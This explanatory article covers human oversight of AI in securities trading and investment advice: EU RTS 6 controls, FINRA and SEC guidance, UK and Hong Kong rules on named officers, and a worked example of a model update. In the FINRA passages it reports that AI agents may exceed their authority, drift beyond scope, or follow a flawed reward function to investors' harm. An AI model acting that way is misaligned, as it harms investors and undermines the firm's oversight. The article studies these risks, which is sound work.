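# Human oversight of AI in securities trading and investment advice: responsible officers, decision logs and escalation

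## How automated trades and advice are made, and where a person can step in

Human oversight of AI in securities trading and investment advice means the rules and working arrangements through which people approve, limit, watch, stop and later examine what software does with investors' money. Much of this software is old. In algorithmic trading, a computer sets at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Professional trading without it is now an exception, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Robo-advisers, which use software to recommend or manage investments with little or no contact with a human adviser, date from the late 2000s. AI agents are newer. They are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, such as researching a share and then placing an order.

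Six regulators matter most here. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that regulates securities markets. It also supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) is the EU's markets regulator and works largely through national authorities, which supervise most firms day to day. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) licenses both firms and the individuals who run their regulated business.

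The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithms have improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may worsen periods of unusual stress. Most oversight rules target this risk.

### One order, from model to market

Suppose a fund's model for forecasting share prices produces an output, called the signal, that favours buying 200,000 shares in a manufacturer. The main EU rulebook for the steps that follow is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which practitioners call RTS 6. It distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms, which determine how. Buying all 200,000 shares at once would push the price up, so an execution algorithm might split this "parent" order into 400 "child" orders of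 500 shares and spread them over the day.

Each child order then goes through pre-trade controls, which automatically check things such as its price and value before it reaches the market. A hard block stops the order, while a soft block warns the trader, who may override it. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten firms that trade with their own money, found that many of them ran these checks on an internal server, so that an order that failed them could not leave the firm's systems.

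A fund that is not a member of the exchange needs a broker to trade there. Some brokers let clients send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's trading code, which is called direct electronic access. The broker must apply its own controls to these orders, separate from any the client has, and only the broker may change the limits in its controls. The fund's order for 500 shares may therefore go through two independent sets of checks.

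At the exchange, software matches buy orders with sell orders. Rauterberg and Mahoney describe how this automated matching mostly replaced trades made face to face on a trading floor or by telephone with a dealer. It also spread trading across many venues. The US industry association SIFMA (2024) counted 16 exchanges, more than 30 alternative trading systems and more than 200 over-the-counter venues for American shares. Matching is the most important step for anyone hoping to intervene, because a firm can cancel an order that is still waiting, but once the order has matched, the firm owns the shares unless the exchange agrees to annul the trade.

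Under RTS 6, a system that watches for disorderly trading must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. A second system looks for market manipulation, and its alerts can come as late as the start of the next trading day, or the end of that day if part of the process is manual. Someone has to pick up each alert and, if it looks serious, escalate it, which means passing it to a person with more authority under set triggers and time limits.

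The last step is record-keeping. The firm must be able to tie every order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. For each material change to the software, it must record the date, what changed, who made the change and who approved it. Under MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment firms, those that use high-frequency techniques must also keep time-sequenced records of all their orders, including cancellations (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025). A full decision log would also record what the system received, decided and did, which version was running and on whose authority it acted. The EU duties cover who, what and when fairly well, but it is harder to record why the model favoured the manufacturer that morning.

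### One customer, from questionnaire to rebalancing

A robo-adviser starts with a questionnaire. The customer enters their income, their goal (such as retirement), the number of years until they need the money, and how they would probably react to a sharp fall in the market. The software turns the answers into a risk score and uses a table or formula to match the score to a portfolio, usually a mix of low-cost funds. Once the customer accepts the portfolio, the software in a managed account trades without their further approval.

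Suppose the score leads to 70% shares and 30% bonds, and the service rebalances whenever the proportion in shares moves five percentage points from its target. A customer who puts in $10,000 begins with $7,000 in shares and $3,000 in bonds. If the shares rise to $9,000 and the bonds stay flat, shares make up 75% of the $12,000 total, so the software sells $600 of shares and buys bonds with the money. This restores the split, with $8,400 in shares and $3,600 in bonds.

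At this point the advice chain joins the order chain, because ESMA lists automated decisions to rebalance a portfolio among the activities that can make trading algorithmic. People made the judgements much earlier, when they wrote the questions, weighted the answers and drew up the table. An error at that stage, such as a question that customers misread, affects everyone who gave the same answers, and no single trade will look wrong.

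### What a person can know in advance

The rebalancing rule above is a fixed-rule algorithm, so anyone who can read it knows beforehand how it will respond to a given input, such as 74% or 75%. Knowing the rule isn't enough to predict its effects on a market, because other traders' programs respond to it.

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data. Its developers can test it on past and simulated markets to learn how it tends to respond, but they cannot tell in advance exactly how it will respond to a situation they haven't tested. The model may also change after approval. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change in a model's output that nobody has tested, and it suggests that firms consider retesting whenever they retrain a machine-learning component. It also tells firms to take account of whether trading signals come from deterministic or non-deterministic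 technology when they set their pre-trade controls. Non-deterministic technology can give different outputs for the same input.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post for FINRA, Greg Ruppert describes AI agents as able to plan and act without predefined rules, and cautions that they may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. An agent may also exceed the authority its user meant to give it. By then, firms had begun to explore using agents to execute trades and to monitor other people's trades. By December, FINRA's advice was stricter. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reported that a quarter of member firms were using generative AI, double the share of a year earlier, and that FINRA's suggested safeguards included keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems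 altogether, along with detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. Because these are suggestions, a firm does not break a rule merely by letting an agent trade. Agents that customers connect to their own brokerage accounts raise a separate problem of responsibility.

### Before, during and after

A person can approve a decision before it takes effect, monitor the system while it runs, or review what it did afterwards. How much time each of these takes depends heavily on the kind of trading.

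A "human in the loop" usually means that nothing happens until someone approves it. If a strategy sends ten orders a second and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, the firm needs 300 reviewers working at once. Approving single orders would make high-frequency trading impossible, since it operates in tiny fractions of a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). There, a person approves the algorithm instead. RTS 6 requires someone chosen by senior management to authorise each deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm. That authorisation covers every order the algorithm then sends. It can be done slowly, and the FCA found that firms did so, releasing algorithms in phases and scrutinising small pilot trades.

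The robo-adviser's $600 sale could wait until tomorrow with little effect on the customer, but the volume of sales makes review difficult. A market rise that pushes one customer past the 75% line pushes many others past it in the same week, and reading 100,000 such sales at 30 seconds each would take about 833 hours. Reviewers would probably read the last thousand less carefully than the first.

With monitoring during trading, or a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This does not slow trading unless something goes wrong. RTS 6 allows five seconds for an alert, in which time the strategy that sends ten orders a second can send 50 more. If a person then takes a minute to understand the alert and act on it, the strategy sends another 600. The last resort is a kill switch, which immediately cancels a firm's or algorithm's outstanding orders and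 stops new ones, but does not affect orders that have already matched.

Reviewing a trade after it is made causes no delay, but it is too late to stop that trade. It can still catch a pattern before it repeats, if someone looks soon enough. The FCA found that at some firms a handful of staff were responsible for handling a large volume of market-abuse alerts, and that alerts often took longer to investigate and close where firms lacked formal procedures.

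### When trading counts as algorithmic

Many of these duties apply only to algorithmic trading, so firms have a reason to argue that a human approver takes their trading outside the definition. Article 4 of MiFID II (EUR-Lex text) defines trading as algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to start the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a venue, process them without determining any parameter, confirm them or handle executed trades. The UK has kept essentially the same wording in the FCA Handbook's entry for *algorithmic trading*.

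ESMA rejects the firms' argument. Trading is still algorithmic if a computer sets any of an order's parameters for a purpose other than routing or post-trade processing, even if a trader must authorise every order before it goes out. The human exception applies only where people determine all the parameters. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity also falls outside the definition, provided the execution isn't algorithmic. ESMA's briefing is not binding, but it shows firms how supervisors are likely to read the law, and the law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* warns clients that seemingly basic automated order processing could fall within the definition. In practice, a firm cannot replace its testing, limits and monitoring with a person who approves each order.

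The UK version of the more detailed rule, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, treats human intervention as limited or absent when an automated system makes decisions at any stage of an order "according to pre-determined parameters". Those words fit a fixed-rule program better than an agent that works out its own steps, so a firm could perhaps try to argue that the rule does not cover its agent. In the EU, ESMA's reading leaves little room for that argument.

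### Duties on firms and duties on individuals

Nearly every sentence of RTS 6, the European Commission's text, sets out what "an investment firm shall" do, and the firm is responsible for any breach. A firm that trades with a third party's algorithm remains, in ESMA's words, "fully and solely responsible" for compliance. RTS 6 also gives some tasks to individuals. One person authorises deployment, a designated staff member restarts a strategy that has hit its limit on repeated executions, and a designated individual must sign off if the firm still wants to send an order that its controls have blocked. The firm has to fill these posts, but RTS 6 sets no personal penalty for the people who hold them. Its preamble also calls for "reduced dependency on a single person or unit", which is a little hard to reconcile with the idea of one officer who is responsible for everything.

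The UK and Hong Kong also place duties on individuals. In the UK, a senior manager can face action personally if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take the steps that a person in that post could reasonably have been expected to take to prevent the breach. In Hong Kong, a responsible officer, a named individual who answers to the regulator for a business, needs the SFC's approval to hold the post and can lose that approval. These rules work only if the firm knows who was in charge of what. The FCA found that most firms kept complete inventories of their algorithms, and that some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. In some cases, though, the inventory did not list the people with permission to operate an algorithm, or the firm had not clearly defined who owned the pre-trade controls.

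### Where the disagreement lies

There are four competing views on what oversight should require. Some regulators and firms think firms' existing duties are enough, because technology-neutral rules apply whether a person or a machine does the work, and so cover new software without amendment. Ruppert notes that FINRA intends its rules to be neutral in this way. Others reply that when a duty falls on a firm, no individual may take responsibility for it, so they want a named officer to answer for each system. A third group would require a person to approve each consequential decision. A fourth thinks people are too slow for that and would rely first on hard limits in the software, with people setting the limits, monitoring the system and stopping it when necessary.

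This dispute is partly about values, but much of it depends on facts that can be checked. The power to stop a system is of little use if a person cannot notice in time that it is failing. An officer can hardly answer for a decision if the log does not show why the system made it, and the case for naming that officer is weaker if personal liability only provides someone to blame. All four views are harder to apply when a customer connects an outside agent that the broker neither built nor chose, or when a system breaks market rules although nobody intended it to.

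## The view that existing duties on firms are enough

American regulators currently act on the view that firms' existing duties are enough. In a May 2026 speech to technologists, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes" of the tools they use and must tell investors how they use them. He added that the SEC will not dictate which models firms must use. He spoke for himself and not for the Commission, so the speech is not binding, but it is a fair guide to what the SEC is likely to write while he runs it.

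He argues mostly from history. The telegraph, the ticker tape and the electronic order book each seemed to need wholly new safeguards, and he thinks people are making the same mistake about AI. He prefers the way the SEC handled electronic trading systems in the 1990s. Its staff first spent several years issuing no-action letters, in which they tell a firm that they won't recommend enforcement if it does what it has described. The SEC then wrote Regulation ATS, which let these systems operate under the rules for brokers instead of those for full exchanges.

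The example slightly weakens Atkins's argument, because it ends with a new rule for a new technology. It better supports the weaker claim that regulators should understand a technology before they write rules for it. In the same speech, he called for new rules on blockchain-based trading, where software doesn't fit neatly into existing legal categories. He didn't call for new rules on AI, although he conceded that opaque models make it harder to see how a decision was made and by whom, and that errors could spread quickly if many firms use the same tools.

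The best case for the view is that a firm knows its own systems better than a regulator does. If the firm must answer for what they do, it has a reason to look for the control that works best for each, which may be a human approver for one system and a hard limit for another. The duty also applies from the day the firm switches a tool on, without anyone having to decide whether the tool counts as AI.

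Financial firms have asked for much the same. In 2026 the US Treasury held roundtables to inform the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body made up mainly of the heads of US financial regulators. The U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026) reports that many participants at the first roundtable, on 4 March, wanted rules based on principles and outcomes, and that some said failing to adopt AI could itself be a risk to financial stability. The Treasury's readout for 19 May also records a request that regulators hold AI to standards no stricter than those for humans.

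But participants also asked for clarity. In March, some wanted regulators to update their expectations for model validation and for keeping a human in the loop for AI agents. In May, they asked for a conversation about liability, particularly where agents buy and sell on someone's behalf. A firm that already knew what its duties required would have less reason to ask. The readouts don't name or count the speakers, so it is hard to tell how common the uncertainty was.

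### What the existing duties require

A US broker that uses a language model to suggest funds to its customers must, under FINRA's Rule 3110, have a supervisory system that fits its business and is reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. The broker must also put a registered principal, a manager qualified to supervise, in charge of each type of business it does, but the rule does not require one for each piece of software. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) makes clear that the duty is the same whether the broker built the model, bought it, or got it as a feature of another product.

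Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires a broker that recommends an investment to a retail customer to act in that customer's best interest and not put its own interest first. The duty applies to the recommendation whether a person or a model made it. If a model has learned to favour funds that pay the broker more, the broker may well have broken the rule even if no employee intended or noticed it.

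Investment advisers, which include most robo-advisers, owe their clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty. The duty covers the whole relationship, so it still applies when the software rebalances a portfolio years after the client filled in the questionnaire. FINRA has no authority over a firm registered only as an adviser, so its guidance on AI is mainly useful to brokers.

These duties are narrower than Atkins's word "outcomes" suggests, because the law holds firms responsible mostly for their conduct, not for the result. A broker hasn't necessarily broken Rule 3110 if its supervisory system was reasonable but still missed a bad recommendation. Regulation Best Interest tests a recommendation as of the time the broker made it, not by how the fund performed afterwards. FINRA has spent two and a half years trying to help firms work out how much care is enough for software whose behaviour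 nobody can fully predict.

### FINRA's guidance, from chatbots to agents

FINRA's Notice 24-09, issued on 27 June 2024, created no new requirements. In it, FINRA warned that generative AI could affect virtually every area of a firm's obligations, and said that firms should evaluate a tool before deploying it. A firm that uses AI within its supervisory system, for example to review staff emails, should have procedures that cover the model's reliability and accuracy, among other things. Firms that found a rule ambiguous could ask FINRA to interpret it.

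FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, was more practical. In a new section, *GenAI*, FINRA suggested that firms might store logs of prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people review the outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias. It also warned that an AI agent may exceed its authority, or reason through so many steps that nobody can easily trace the result. A badly designed reward function, the score that a system learns to maximise, could also lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. FINRA asked firms to consider where to put a human in the loop and how to restrict what agents do, but left the answers to them. Its members still used generative AI mostly to summarise documents and extract information from them.

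FINRA's wording became weaker on one point. In 2024 it wrote that a firm's procedures "should address" the accuracy of an AI model used in supervision, but in the later text it wrote that they "may consider" it. This may only be a change in drafting style, but a compliance officer who compares the two texts can't easily tell whether FINRA expects a written procedure on model accuracy or merely suggests one.

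FINRA (2025) told readers not to infer that its report requires any practice beyond existing law and rules. Law firms still used firmer language. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) described FINRA as "articulating expectations" for governance, testing and monitoring. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) told clients that FINRA expects them to change their written supervisory procedures where necessary. This has some basis, since Rule 3110 requires written procedures. A cautious firm would probably adopt the report's suggestions anyway, because after a failure an examiner could ask why it had ignored them.

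FINRA returned to agents in a post by Ruppert on 27 January 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). Ruppert described six types of agent that firms were starting to explore, including the trade execution agent, which analyses the market, generates a strategy and carries out the trades. He noted that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees, but he did not explain how a firm should supervise any of the six types. He invited firms to tell FINRA what they were doing. His post, too, created no new requirements.

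FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, contained the most concrete advice. FINRA now warned that agents can drift beyond their intended scope and compound their own hallucinated errors, as Almazora reported, and that limited auditability may make the risks worse. It suggested that firms keep agents out of trading systems. Taken literally, this would rule out the trade execution agents that Ruppert had described ten months earlier without objecting to them.

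Only Rule 3110 and the other rules that FINRA cites are binding. The prompt logs, version tracking, human review and shutdown authority are suggestions, except where another rule, such as one on record-keeping, requires them. But if a trading agent loses customers' money, the broker that runs it will find it harder to argue that its supervision was reasonable, now that FINRA has advised against giving agents that access.

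### The rule that the SEC proposed and withdrew

The SEC once tried to write a specific rule. On 26 July 2023 it proposed one on predictive data analytics, meaning software that predicts or steers how investors behave. Jim Hamilton's blog (2023) recorded that Chair Gary Gensler and two other commissioners voted for it and two voted against. A firm that used such technology to interact with investors would have had to look for conflicts of interest that put the firm ahead of the investor, and eliminate them or neutralise their effect. It would also have needed written policies, a documented review of them at least once a year, and records. The proposal centred oversight on testing and paperwork rather than on a person approving what the software did.

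Gensler's argument in the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* depended on what a firm sets its software to maximise. Suppose a brokerage app can show a customer one of two messages. One promotes an index fund and scores 10 for expected benefit to the customer and 1 for revenue to the firm. The other promotes options trading and scores 6 for benefit and 8 for revenue. The software will show the index fund message if it counts only the customer's benefit (10 to 6), but the options message if it gives the firm's revenue equal weight (14 to 11). In the second case, it will promote options to every customer with similar scores without any employee having recommended them.

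Gensler also pointed to a gap in the law, since Regulation Best Interest applies to recommendations and a flashing button or a push notification may not be one. Crenshaw (2023), who supported the proposal, observed in *Statement on Conflicts of Interest* that investors may now get push notifications where they once got recommendations from a person.

SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce thought existing duties dealt with the problem. In her dissent, *Through the Looking Glass*, Peirce (2023) argued that the SEC's proposal wasn't neutral because it put certain technologies through a uniquely harsh review. Its definition was also so broad that it would cover a spreadsheet that helps allocate a customer's assets, as the SEC acknowledged in its release. The SEC also warned there that firms using "black box" models would probably be unable to comply unless they changed the models, for example by building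 in ways to explain the results. Peirce asked how a firm could know that it had tested enough to find one conflicted factor among thousands. She also doubted the SEC's estimate that the initial work would take 350 hours for a firm with complex technology and 25 hours for a firm with simple technology.

Peirce also objected that firms could not satisfy the rule by disclosing a conflict. The SEC's Investor Advocate, Cristina Martin Firvida, defended that part of the rule. She accepted in her letter, the Office of the Investor Advocate's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2024), that the definition needed another look. But she doubted that disclosures about very complex and opaque technologies would be simple and clear. She added that the proposal was not a major departure, because Regulation Best Interest and the fiduciary duty already forbid firms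 from putting their own interests first, even if they disclose the conflict.

This last point supports Peirce's position about as much as Martin Firvida's. If existing duties already prohibit the conduct, a new prohibition adds little for recommendations and advice. The proposal would, however, have added coverage of interactions that are not recommendations, and a set procedure for finding conflicts that a firm may not know it has.

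Commissioner Mark Uyeda also voted against the proposal, but left some room for a narrower one. Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Proposals re*, called it unnecessary and repeated an earlier warning that "today's specific proposal will be tomorrow's outdated rule". He added that if the SEC wanted to cover interactions outside Regulation Best Interest, it should have limited the proposal to those. Martin Firvida, on the other side, asked for a tighter definition. Their positions seem to have been the beginning of a compromise, but no final rule came of it.

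Industry groups wanted the SEC to drop its predictive data analytics proposal entirely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trades Letter to SEC on Predictive Data Analytics Proposal* called it "unnecessary, inadequately reasoned, and fatally flawed". In *Wagner, Hill, Hagerty, Rounds Slam SEC's Predictive Data Proposal*, published by Rep. Ann Wagner's office, four members of Congress objected that the SEC should ask Congress for explicit authority if it meant to regulate technology.

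In June 2025, under Atkins, the SEC withdrew the proposal together with 13 others. The SEC's notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), gives no reasons specific to this proposal. The SEC stated only that it did not intend to issue final rules and would publish a new proposal if it returned to the subject. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules Impacting Investment Advisers, Investment Companies and Broker-Dealers* reports that Atkins told Congress earlier that month the agency would consider how rules overlap and burdens build up. The withdrawal followed a change of administration, and the notice contains no finding that existing duties had worked. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that those duties are enough, and it did not close the gap that Gensler described.

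### Where general duties work, and where firms have to guess

The episode does support one part of the technology-neutral case. The SEC wanted its definition to cover technologies that didn't exist yet, and the definition it wrote also covered spreadsheets. FINRA relied on general duties and extended its guidance to AI agents within eighteen months of Notice 24-09, without writing a new rule for them. A regulator that defines the scope of its rules by type of model will probably either miss the next type or include much of what firms already do.

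Some specific rules, though, apply whatever model a firm uses. The five-second limit for alerts in RTS 6, the EU rulebook from 2017, applies as easily to a machine-learning strategy as to a fixed-rule one because it concerns orders rather than models. Similarly, the Market Access Rule in the United States makes brokers put automatic limits on orders, whatever generates them. A regulator can therefore be quite specific about oversight without dictating which models firms use, an option that Atkins did not discuss.

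A firm whose only duty is to be reasonable has to guess what counts as reasonable. If a broker's model produces 2,000 recommendations a week and 20 are bad, a reviewer who checks a random 5% will find one bad recommendation a week on average. In roughly one week in three the reviewer will find none and may conclude that the model is fine. This may be a reasonable system, given the cost of checking everything, or perhaps the broker should check 20% or choose the sample by risk. Neither Rule 3110 nor FINRA's guidance on AI gives a figure, so the broker may learn the answer only when an examiner disagrees with its choice. Peirce asked whether any firm could feel confident about what examiners would expect under the 2023 proposal, and firms could ask the same about a general duty.

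Holding AI to standards no stricter than those for humans, as the industry requests, could also allow much more concentrated harm. If 200 human advisers each get one recommendation in a hundred wrong, their mistakes will mostly differ, but a model with the same error rate may repeat one mistake for, say, every customer who is close to retirement.

Some evidence suggests that firms are worried about AI and haven't yet settled what to do. Almazora (2026) reported in *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* that 85% of firms in a July 2026 survey named AI as their top compliance concern, up 28 percentage points from 2025. A month later, Shaw (2026) reported in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that firms were using AI more than ever but that few had clear policies on human oversight of it. They may not know what regulators want, or they may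 doubt that anyone will check. The general duty had not yet led many of them to write down who oversees the software. Examiners could change that, though mainly at the firms they examine. Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that the SEC's priorities for fiscal 2027 include new reviews of brokers under Regulation Best Interest.

Existing guidance can also leave out the newest systems. According to the U.S. Treasury, Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, told its May roundtable that recently revised guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models is not meant to apply to generative or agentic AI. In securities, Atkins's principle covers the tools that firms deploy, but it is much less clear what follows when a customer connects their own agent. That question reached Congress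 in a letter of June 2026.

A duty on the firm may not make any particular person in it responsible. Under Rule 3110, firms assign principals by type of business, but a single language model might draft recommendations for one desk, answer customers for another and screen alerts for a third. Each desk's principal could reasonably assume that another principal, or the technology department, had checked the model itself.

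## The view that a named officer must answer for each system

If three desks share a language model and each manager assumes that someone else has checked it, an obvious remedy is to name one person who must check it. Four legal scholars based in Australia, Luxembourg and Hong Kong have argued for this. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues, 2020) proposed adapting existing rules on managers' personal responsibility to AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2021), by the same four, went further and argued that nobody should escape liability by claiming that a model was a black box, meaning that people could not understand or foresee what it did.

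Both papers have the subtitle *Putting the Human in the Loop*, but the human in question is, unusually, a manager who answers for the system and may never approve a trade.

### Why supervise the manager instead of the model

The argument starts from the limits of outside supervision. Developers know far more about a model than its users or regulators do. A model's behaviour depends on its data, so it may pass a test on one dataset and fail on another. Models also react to one another, and a firm cannot fully test those interactions on its own. In *Regulating AI in Finance*, a post for Oxford's law faculty, Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues added that regulators could not control AI by traditional means alone, even with unlimited resources and expertise.

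Buckley and colleagues considered some alternatives. A regulator could license each model before use, but licensing is slow and costly, and firms amend their software almost daily. Small improvements might not be worth the cost of a new licence, and a model that keeps learning soon differs from the one the regulator approved. The law could instead give an algorithm limited legal personality and its own capital, and switch it off when claims had used up the money. But nobody can set the right amount of capital for a system whose risks are unclear. Punishing the software is pointless because fines and disqualification have little effect on it. Punishing the firm usually requires proof of negligence or bad intent, which is hard to find if nobody can establish how the system worked.

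The case against licensing is strongest for models that firms retrain often and much weaker for a robo-adviser whose table of portfolios changes once a year.

A named officer has a career to lose and can demand tests, refuse a purchase or switch a system off. The regulator can ask who tested the model, on what data and with what result, without understanding the model. However, a regulator that cannot judge the model may not be able to judge whether the tests were the right ones, and an officer might satisfy it with many irrelevant results. But the regulator needs no great expertise to notice that a test is missing, that a system has no owner or that someone ignored a warning.

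### Due diligence, explanation and review

Buckley and colleagues propose giving the responsible manager three tools. One is due diligence, which takes place before the firm buys, adopts or deploys a system. The manager must review what the system does and map the data it uses, looking for bias, gaps and poor quality. For a model that forecasts share prices, the manager might check whether the training data include companies that later went bankrupt. If they don't, the model has been trained only on companies that survived and will probably underestimate the risk of a total loss.

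For as long as a firm uses a system, someone must be able to explain its functions, limits and risks to a senior manager, regulator, court or customer. The level of detail needed depends on who the explanation is for and how much harm the system could do. Buckley and colleagues recommend a checklist by the statistician David Spiegelhalter. One of its questions is whether something simpler and more transparent would work just as well. That may be the most useful question to ask about a robo-adviser, because a table that matches ten risk scores to ten portfolios is easy to explain, and a neural network might not choose any better.

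They also want regulators to create independent, multidisciplinary review committees to advise on AI. Their best example is Axon, a maker of police body cameras, which accepted its ethics board's recommendation not to use facial recognition in the cameras. They concede that other such committees have achieved less. The manager and the board would remain responsible whatever the committee advised, although a manager who had followed its advice would no doubt cite it in their defence.

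The proposal has some official support. In June 2020 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for securities regulators, consulted on guidance about AI. The first proposed measure was that regulators should consider requiring firms to designate senior managers to oversee AI from development to monitoring. The final guidance, in 2021, added that a suitably senior person or group should sign off each system's first deployment and substantial updates. The guidance does not bind national regulators.

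### How regulators name people now

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and has covered asset managers and most other investment firms since December 2019. Senior managers need a regulator's approval, and each has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what they answer for. To act against a senior manager under the duty of responsibility, the regulator has to prove that the firm committed a breach, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened, and that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

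This leaves managers more of the black-box defence than Buckley and colleagues suggest. Pleading that nobody understood the model is not enough, because a sensible manager might have refused to deploy it. But a manager may still have a complete defence if staff tested the model properly and the manager could not reasonably have foreseen how it would fail.

Certified staff rank below senior managers. The regulators do not approve them in advance, but the firm must assess them as fit and proper at least once a year. Certified staff include people who approve the deployment of a trading algorithm or a change to one, and people with significant responsibility for checking that the algorithm still complies with the rules.

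The UK has no senior manager post for AI, and regulators do not think it needs one, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In many firms, responsibility for AI falls mainly on the holder of the chief operations function, who also runs internal operations and technology. That post exists only at banks and the larger or more complex investment firms, which face additional requirements, as DLA Piper's *Financial Services in Focus* explains. At a small trading firm, one of the directors may be responsible instead.

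In Hong Kong, a securities firm needs at least two responsible officers for each regulated activity, one of whom must always be available to supervise it. Since the SFC's 2016 circular, the firm must also name a manager-in-charge for each of eight core functions, including risk management, IT and compliance. At a small firm, one person may cover several of these functions, and the board must approve a document that sets out who does what. For electronic trading, the SFC's Code of Conduct also requires at least one responsible officer (or executive officer, at a bank) to be responsible for the overall management and supervision of the system. This is about as close as any of the four jurisdictions comes to requiring one officer per system, but the duty does not cover models that only give advice.

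EU rules require a named person for certain decisions, rather than a named holder of a post. Under Article 5 of RTS 6, senior management chooses who authorises a deployment or substantial update. That person could be different for each algorithm, and no regulator has to approve the choice. Senior management must also approve a yearly report on whether the firm's systems and controls comply. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes the whole management body responsible for technology risk in general.

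US rules place duties on both the chief executives of brokers and the staff who develop trading algorithms. Under the Market Access Rule, the chief executive of a broker with access to an exchange must certify each year that the firm's risk controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them. The certification does not cover the trading strategies whose orders pass through those controls. Since January 2017, FINRA has required employees of its member firms to register and pass a traders' exam if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares. Those who supervise this work day to day must also register. A robo-adviser registered with the SEC must appoint a chief compliance officer to administer its policies, but does not have to name anyone to answer for the model that chooses portfolios.

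### What the officer would have to do

None of these regimes gives the officer a full list of tasks. The table below combines what RTS 6 requires, what the FCA has found at trading firms and what Buckley and colleagues propose.

| Task | What the officer arranges | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of every system, with its version, data sources, owner and authorised operators | Two desks share a model and neither knows who maintains it |
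| Sign-off | Tests by someone who did not build the system, and written conditions for its use | The developer is the only person who has checked the work |
| Change approval | A test for which updates are material, and a named approver for those | Small updates add up to a system that nobody has tested |
| Limits | An owner for each limit, and a rule on who may override it | A trader raises a limit to get an order through |
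| Stop authority | Someone on every shift who can stop the system without asking permission | Staff look for a manager while the system keeps trading |
| Incident reporting | Triggers and deadlines for telling the officer and, where necessary, the regulator | The officer learns of a failure from a customer |

Suppose a UK trading firm uses a machine-learning model to set how quickly it executes large orders. The model estimates how busy the market is and paces each order to a target of 8% of trading volume. Its developers want to retrain it and add a live feed of volumes from several exchanges. The responsible officer, a senior manager, has delegated sign-off to a certified member of staff.

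The inventory lists two desks that use the model, so the officer makes sure that both know about the update. The update also needs full testing, because it changes 7% of decisions compared with the last version that the firm fully tested, and the officer's policy requires full testing when that figure is above 5%. The developers call the update routine because it changes only 3% of the current version's decisions on 50,000 past orders, but that comparison leaves out the changes from two earlier updates that also went through as routine.

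A tester who had no part in building the model runs it on a year of archived data and finds nothing wrong. The approver asks where the data came from and learns that a supplier had cleaned it. The live feed won't be as clean, so the approver allows the update on only 5% of orders for two weeks, with a hard block on any order that would take the firm above 10% of market volume. The block takes its volume figures from a separate source. The firm records the change, the test results, the conditions and the names of the developer and approver.

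On the fourth day the new feed counts every trade twice. This doubles the model's estimate of market volume, so it places orders that would make up 16% of the true volume. The hard block rejects them. After 20 rejections in ten minutes, an alert goes to the trader on duty. The trader has standing authority to stop the model, and restores the old version without phoning anyone. The officer hears about it within 15 minutes.

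No oversized order reached an exchange, so the firm may have nothing to report. But a UK senior manager must disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told, and other firms may buy the same feed. The officer must decide whether that justifies a call to the FCA.

The test on archived data could not have revealed the fault. Buckley and colleagues warn that testing may be worth little if the test data differ from the data in use. If the FCA investigated, the officer could point to the pilot, the separate volume figures and the record of why the approver had insisted on them. An officer whose firm had released the same update on every order without asking about the data would be in a much weaker position.

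### Where the UK stands

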